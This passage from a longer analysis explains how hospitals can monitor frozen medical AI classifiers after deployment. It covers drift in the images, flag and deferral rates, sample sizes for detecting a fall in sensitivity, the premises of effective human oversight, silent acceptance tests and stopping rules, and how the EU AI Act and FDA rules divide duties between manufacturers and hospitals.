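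Diabetic eye screening in Thailand is an earlier example of how much inputs can vary within one programme. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* drew on photographs from 2015 and 2017, taken with seven models of camera whose resolution ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels. Specialists had to decide which photographs were gradable before they could judge the disease. A classifier that rejects an ungradable photograph defers the patient, who may then have to travel far to see a specialist. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that most patients with diabetes in Thailand live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. A strict quality limit could leave some of them with no diagnosis, while a loose one would let the classifier give unreliable grades to bad photographs.

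When the images change, the hospital has to find out whether the cause is the machine or the patients. A phantom, a test object that technicians image regularly, can help because it stays the same. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used routine phantom images to compare the settings of mammography machines across the United Kingdom. De Vries and colleagues suggest using phantoms that look like real breasts to monitor AI. If the classifier's score for such a phantom jumped after an upgrade, the cause would have to be the equipment or the software.

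### Watching scores, coverage and deferrals

A hospital can also monitor the classifier's outputs by recording the distribution of scores and the share of patients flagged each week, and comparing them with its human readers' decisions on the same patients. Kelly and colleagues did this in London because they had no diagnoses yet. Large shifts show up quickly in the flag rate. About 260 examinations give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.3% to 10.9%, the difference between the two Hologic machines.

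That figure assumes a stable mix of patients, and in London the mix varied a lot from week to week. Human readers don't provide a stable comparison either, since the first reader's recall rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7% at one service and fell from 5.3% to 4.7% at the other during the study. An alarm limit tight enough to catch a small shift would therefore often raise false alarms.

Coverage, the share of patients whose images the classifier reads, needs its own record, because a classifier can also fail by not receiving the images. In Aberdeen, a coding error ended the mammographers' sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the program never received the mammograms of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible. It rejected the mammograms of another 1,260 women as outside its intended use. The study covered 63% of the 17,421 women who attended. The gaps did not affect patients' care, because two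 people read every mammogram anyway. If the program had replaced one of them, the women it missed would have needed another reader at short notice.

If a classifier defers some cases to clinicians, the hospital should also record how many it defers and why. A jump like the one in the thyroid study, from 31% to 63% of cases, would be obvious within days. A fall is easier to overlook because clinicians with less work have no reason to complain, but it may mean that the classifier has become more confident in its errors.

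### Why a steady flag rate can hide a loss of accuracy

None of these measures gives the error rate, which cannot be calculated from unlabelled data without further assumptions. In screening, the flag rate is a particularly poor guide to missed cancers because nearly all the women flagged are healthy.

| Per 1,000 women | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Healthy women flagged | 50 | 52 |
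| Flag rate | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |

The classifier misses three times as many cancers as before, but its flag rate is exactly the same. Monitoring the images might not reveal the change either, if it affects only a small part of each one.

In the London study, by contrast, the images and the flag rate had changed a great deal, but the program still ranked women as well as before. A hospital that withdrew the program on that evidence would have discarded a good classifier with a bad threshold. A change in inputs is therefore a reason to collect diagnoses sooner, starting with patients imaged on the new equipment, and perhaps to return to full human reading in the meantime.

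### Watching errors once diagnoses arrive

Once diagnoses come in, the hospital can calculate sensitivity, specificity and the error rate among the cases the classifier decided itself. False alarms are found first, because doctors examine recalled women within weeks. Missed cancers take much longer to find, because a woman whom everyone has cleared gets no further test. Her cancer may be found only when she has symptoms or at her next screening, which in Britain is three years later.

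A classifier's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on the follow-up period. With the same Google program and threshold, Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only cancers found by screening, and 54.1% when they also counted those diagnosed over the following 39 months. Human readers do no better when the later cancers are included, and the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%. If a hospital compares its early figures with a supplier's long-term figures, or the reverse, the difference in follow-up will look like a change in performance.

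Software can continuously extract diagnoses from written reports. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025) recommends language models for this because they can handle large numbers of reports. However, the models' labelling errors affect the monitoring figures. If the rate of false labels stays constant, a sudden fall in measured sensitivity is still informative, but a new report template or a new version of the language model could cause such a fall even if the classifier performs as well as before. Having radiologists check a small random sample of the labels each month would help to distinguish a change in labelling from a change in the classifier's performance.

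### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to show

Suppose a screening classifier's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, using the normal approximation, the number of women with confirmed cancer has to be

n = [1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86.

If 1% of women have cancer, the hospital needs about 8,600 examinations. Smaller falls take far longer to detect.

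| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cancers | Examinations at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 24 | 2,400 |
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 8,600 |
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 31,600 |

These numbers assume that the hospital knows the original 90% exactly. If it has to estimate that figure from its own earlier patients, it needs about 200 cancers from before the change and 200 from after. Testing each month's new cases at the 5% level wouldn't solve the problem, because a single month would contain too few cancers to detect anything but a very large drop, and the hospital would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

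In Aberdeen, 17,421 women attended in just over seven months. At that rate, 8,600 examinations would take about three and a half months, or nearly six at the coverage the program achieved, plus the wait for diagnoses. The whole London study found 73 cancers, which would have given Kelly and colleagues about a 75% chance of detecting a fall of ten points if they had never changed the threshold. They estimate that checking whether the program works equally well for a particular group of women requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in that group alone.

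By the time a hospital has 86 confirmed cancers, a classifier with 80% sensitivity will have missed about 17 of them, compared with 9 at the old rate. Whether the eight or nine additional women whose cancers it missed are harmed depends on whether a person also read their mammograms.

The delay is much shorter for brain haemorrhage. The Emory scans contained 3,136 reported bleeds in a year, so 86 would accumulate in about ten days. The radiologist's report usually provides the label soon after the scan. But a fall in performance limited to one rare type of bleed could still take months to detect.

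## What human oversight requires in practice and in law

At Emory, a radiologist read every head scan and reported the roughly 580 bleeds that the detector had missed. Arrangements like this lie behind a common argument, that a frozen classifier is safe because a clinician supervises it and will correct its mistakes. The argument needs five premises:

- The wrong case reaches a person.
- That person judges it independently of the classifier.
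- They are more accurate than the classifier on such cases.
- They have the time and authority to overrule it.
- Someone sees patterns across cases.

A clinician corrects an error only if the case reaches them, they judge it independently, their judgment is correct and they can act on it. If 80% of errors met the first condition, and 80% of the remaining errors met each condition after it, clinicians would correct 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the errors. Recognizing a pattern of errors across cases doesn't help a patient whose error was already missed, but it limits how many more patients the same fault affects.

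### What would show that each premise holds

Whether a clinician sees the cases a classifier gets wrong depends on what the hospital does with the classifier's confident answers. To check this, the hospital has to take a random sample of all cases, including the confident ones, get an independent diagnosis for each, and count how many of the classifier's errors a clinician would have seen.

Because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer, a clinician who reads a scan after seeing the classifier's all-clear is not giving an independent second opinion. A hospital can measure this effect by having clinicians record a reading before they see the classifier's answer, then comparing it with their final reading. The cases that matter are those where the first reading was right and the classifier was wrong. If clinicians switch to the wrong answer in a third of these cases,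 the hospital loses a third of the corrections it expected from them. Such cases are rare in ordinary work, so the hospital may need to run a test using archived images with known diagnoses, though clinicians may behave differently when no patient depends on their reading.

Human oversight depends on how accurate the supervising clinician is on the cases the classifier gets wrong, which the clinician's overall accuracy may not predict well. A radiologist who is right 94% of the time overall might be right about only 60% of those cases if the same faint shadows mislead both the radiologist and the classifier. Measuring this requires diagnoses from biopsy, follow-up or a separate panel, because the clinician's own readings can't be used to check themselves.

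Oversight takes more reading time when the rule defers more images. Suppose a clinic takes 200 thyroid images a day and a radiologist needs five minutes for each deferred one. If the thyroid rule defers 31% of them, as it did on the source data, the radiologist would spend about 5 hours reading 62 images. If it defers 63%, as it did on the second dataset, the radiologist would spend 10.5 hours reading 126. A clinic that had planned for 5 hours would have to delay patients or hurry the readings.

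Authority is harder to measure, because a low override rate could mean that the classifier is good or that clinicians have stopped questioning its results. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that an approval step does not prove effective oversight. It asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode a confident recommendation, what the clinician saw, the confidence score and model version, and whether intervention was possible. A hospital that keeps such records can also check how often the overrides were right.

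A radiologist at Stanford who noticed one unflagged edema would have had reason to correct that report, but not to suspect that the network was missing 120 of 121 cases. Seeing that pattern requires counting errors across all the readers, so the hospital needs a named person who receives their corrections. It could test this arrangement by deleting the flags for one finding on one scanner from a copy of the records and timing how long that person takes to notice.

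### A local acceptance test

A hospital can collect much of this evidence before the classifier affects any patient, by running it without showing its output to anyone. It then receives the hospital's real images, with their missing files and odd formats, and its answers can't influence the clinicians whose reports may later help label the cases. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program this way in London.

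Before anyone looks at results, the hospital should write down the software version, the operating thresholds, the confidence limits and what counts as a pass. Otherwise it's easy to find a threshold or a subset of patients for which the results look acceptable. Kelly and colleagues set a target for the recall rate in advance.

Suppose the classifier handles 3,000 examinations during the silent run. The hospital then has experts label every flagged and deferred case, but only a sample of 400 from the cases the classifier confidently cleared.

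| Classifier's answer | Patients | Labelled | Diseased in the sample | Estimated diseased in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Deferred | 600 | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Cleared | 2,100 | 400 | 4 | 21 |

Each labelled case in the bottom row represents 5.25 patients, so the four diseased ones imply about 21 silent misses, roughly a tenth of the 201 diseased patients. The experts would have seen no sign of these misses if they had labelled only flagged and deferred cases. The estimate is rough, because finding four diseased cases among 400 is consistent with anywhere from about 6 to 53 misses.

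The classifier answered 2,400 of the 3,000 cases, a coverage of 80%. It was wrong about 180 healthy patients and an estimated 21 diseased ones, a selective error of 8.4%. A hospital should report the two kinds of error separately, because a new threshold that prevented 60 false alarms but caused 20 more misses would still lower the selective error.

The same calculations are needed for each patient group and scanner, and for combinations of them where there are enough cases. Workload also needs to be broken down by time, because a reader who could handle the weekly total may still fall behind if half the deferrals arrive on Monday mornings.

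A stopping rule sets out which result suspends the classifier, who makes that decision and how the department will work without the classifier. Suppose the hospital accepts disease in 1% of the cases that the classifier confidently clears. After launch, it rereads 200 of these cases every four weeks and suspends the classifier if it finds six or more misses. If the true rate rose to 4%, the chance of a stop would be 81% in any one period. If the rate stayed at 1%, the chance of a needless stop would be 1.6% per period, or about 19% over a year. A hospital that finds this too high can require a second sample before it suspends the classifier, but this would also delay necessary stops.

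A silent run can't show how clinicians behave once they see the output. A supervised period should follow, in which clinicians still read every case and the hospital measures how often they change a correct reading to a wrong one after seeing the output.

Published guidance covers parts of this. The statement by five radiology societies, cited earlier for its warning about algorithmic aversion, is addressed to developers, regulators and buyers, and suggests ways to monitor a tool's stability and safety in use. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline on the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act, so it starts from legal compliance. Researchers tend to be more specific. Chapagai and colleagues recommend re-tuning thresholds on local cases, and Kelly and colleagues say how many cancers a subgroup check needs. These sources differ mostly in emphasis, but a hospital that followed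 only the advice about the tool's user could follow all of it and still never check a case the tool had confidently cleared.

### Review that loosens in Utah

A hospital that starts by checking every AI output will eventually want to check fewer. A pilot in Utah shows one way to do this, though with a prescribing system rather than a frozen image classifier. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. From the 101st patient on, review can find an error only after the prescription has been issued.

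If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate p could still be as high as the value at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%.

At a 3% error rate, there would be about 30 errors in 1,000 patients. If only five of the 100 patients belonged to a small group, the error rate in that group could still be about 45%, even if all five decisions were correct.

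An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI renew existing prescriptions, and the state has published its agreement for the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers sample about 10%. Counting by drug class is sensible because a safe record with one type of drug is weak evidence about another. But the later sampling could easily miss errors. If 10 of the next 1,000 renewals were wrong, the sample would have a 35% chance of containing none of them.

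For a screening classifier, a fixed number of patients would be an even worse guide to when to loosen review. When 1% of women have cancer, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 do, in which case their results can't show whether the classifier misses cancers. A hospital should loosen review only after it has seen a set number of patients with the disease in each group it is worried about.

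### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they do not yet apply to medical devices. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) explains that most devices with AI would fall under the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed these requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, hospitals and manufacturers work mainly under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

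Even after that date, many frozen classifiers will be exempt. The requirements apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the whole type and model, so a manufacturer that sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling more, as long as the design stays the same. It also covers the hospitals that use the system. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but it is less clear whether every public hospital counts as one. The exemption gives manufacturers another reason to leave a classifier frozen, even one that has begun to lose accuracy.

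The European Commission's *Article 14* requires manufacturers to design covered systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, notice unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, override an answer and stop the system. The manufacturer can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. The article requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification.

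Hospitals are "deployers" under the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out their duties. They must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must also monitor the system and, if it may present a risk, suspend it and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. The article sets no error rate that triggers a suspension, so a hospital needs its own stopping rule to know when the duty applies.

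Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for breast screening, because a missed cancer may be found years later, and nobody could establish the classifier's output without the log.

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft law for placing little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities. The final Act requires hospitals to choose competent overseers, but it still doesn't specify what those overseers should do with an individual case. A related duty to support staff in learning about AI is already in force, and the Omnibus added that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

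More changes may come before 2028. By August 2027, the European Commission has to identify duties that it can limit because the device rules offer equal or better protection. The list of duties it may limit includes the oversight duties in Article 14 but not the hospital duties in Article 26. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, reports that Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices entirely into device law, but that the Council's preference for two parallel sets of rules prevailed. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify devices, says the move would not have changed the requirements developers have to meet.

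A separate bill to simplify the device rules, proposed on 16 December 2025 (European Parliament, 2025), might still free medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons. Parliament was due to vote on it in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### FDA rules on changes and monitoring

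American rules focus on the manufacturer and the product. A significant change to a device generally requires a new submission. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA recommends that the plan assess the likely impact of the changes. A manufacturer could use such a plan to prepare for threshold changes at individual hospitals, but few devices have one.

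Part 803 of the federal device regulations requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules work better for a device that breaks than for one that slowly loses accuracy, because each extra missed diagnosis looks like one of the occasional misses everyone expected. The FDA can order further surveillance of some devices, but that is not a routine duty to measure accuracy at each hospital.

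### Local tests, patient groups and deferral

Neither system of rules expressly requires a hospital to run a local acceptance test.

| | EU AI Act, once it applies | FDA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Hospitals must ensure that input data under their control are relevant and representative for the intended purpose | No acceptance test required of hospitals |
| Results by patient group | Article 13 requires manufacturers to give them in the instructions "when appropriate" | For radiology triage software, manufacturers must test enough cases from important subsets, including types of image |
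| Deferral | No duty to build it in, but overseers must be able to disregard an answer | No general duty to build it in |

The European rule on input data comes closest to requiring a local test. A hospital would probably break this rule if it sent bedside X-rays to a classifier that the manufacturer intended for X-rays of standing patients. But a hospital could send the right kind of image and still have an edema problem like Stanford's, because the rule covers the inputs and not the accuracy of the answers.

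Section 892.2080 of the American device regulations sets quite demanding requirements on subsets for triage software. But these apply to the manufacturer's test before clearance, and a hospital that buys the software may have fewer older patients or more small bleeds than the hospitals in that test. The European phrase "when appropriate" leaves room for dispute about which groups belong in the instructions.

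The Omnibus gives European hospitals a legal basis for their own subgroup audits. They may, but need not, process sensitive data such as race when this is strictly necessary to detect harmful bias and other data would not be enough. The conditions forbid passing the data to other parties, so a hospital relying on this provision could not simply send its patients' racial data to the manufacturer for analysis.

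A classifier that never deferred a case and answered every one with high confidence could satisfy both sets of rules if a clinician could overrule it. Neither set requires anyone to check a random sample of the confident answers.

### Manufacturer or hospital

One argument for making manufacturers do the testing is that they have the training data, know which patient groups supplied few images, and are the only ones who can repair the model. They also see results from many customers, so they can warn other hospitals when the model fails at one. A small hospital may have no statistician and too few patients to detect a fall in sensitivity quickly. It also seems unfair to sell a product as validated and leave each buyer to discover whether it works.

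But only the hospital has the images, the later diagnoses and knowledge of recent local changes, such as a replaced scanner. It also controls the staffing, which determines whether deferred cases get a careful reading. A manufacturer that evaluates its own product has a commercial reason to favor good results. Pooling data across customers is a major advantage for the manufacturer, but it can hide a failure at one hospital. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% at one of ten equally large hospitals, the pooled figure would still be 89%.

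The European rules let a manufacturer shift much of the oversight work to hospitals. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, which the manufacturer writes and which include the oversight measures it leaves to them. A long list of recommended checks could therefore protect the manufacturer legally even if no hospital has the staff to carry them out. Something similar happened in Aberdeen without any such law, when the supplier recommended recalibration but the hospital had no time to do it.

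Resetting a threshold may also count as a substantial modification of the system, which under Article 25 of the AI Act would give the hospital the manufacturer's duties. The Omnibus confirms that the original manufacturer is then no longer the provider of that system, although it must share what it knows about limitations and failures. Changes that the manufacturer planned in its original assessment are not substantial modifications, so manufacturers could remove most of the risk by having a range of local thresholds assessed in advance. Otherwise, hospitals may keep a bad threshold to avoid taking on those duties.

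The most workable division gives each job to the party that can do it. The manufacturer would supply a silent mode, complete logs, approved threshold ranges and results by group from earlier sites, and would warn all its customers when one of them finds a fault. The hospital would draw the sample, obtain the diagnoses and keep the power to stop using the classifier. Labelling is the expensive part, because two experts each spending three minutes a case would need a total of 130 hours for the 1,300 cases in the example above. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA assigns that cost, so the purchase contract must. The contract must also set a deadline for the manufacturer to respond to a failed test and give the hospital the right to switch the classifier off without penalty.
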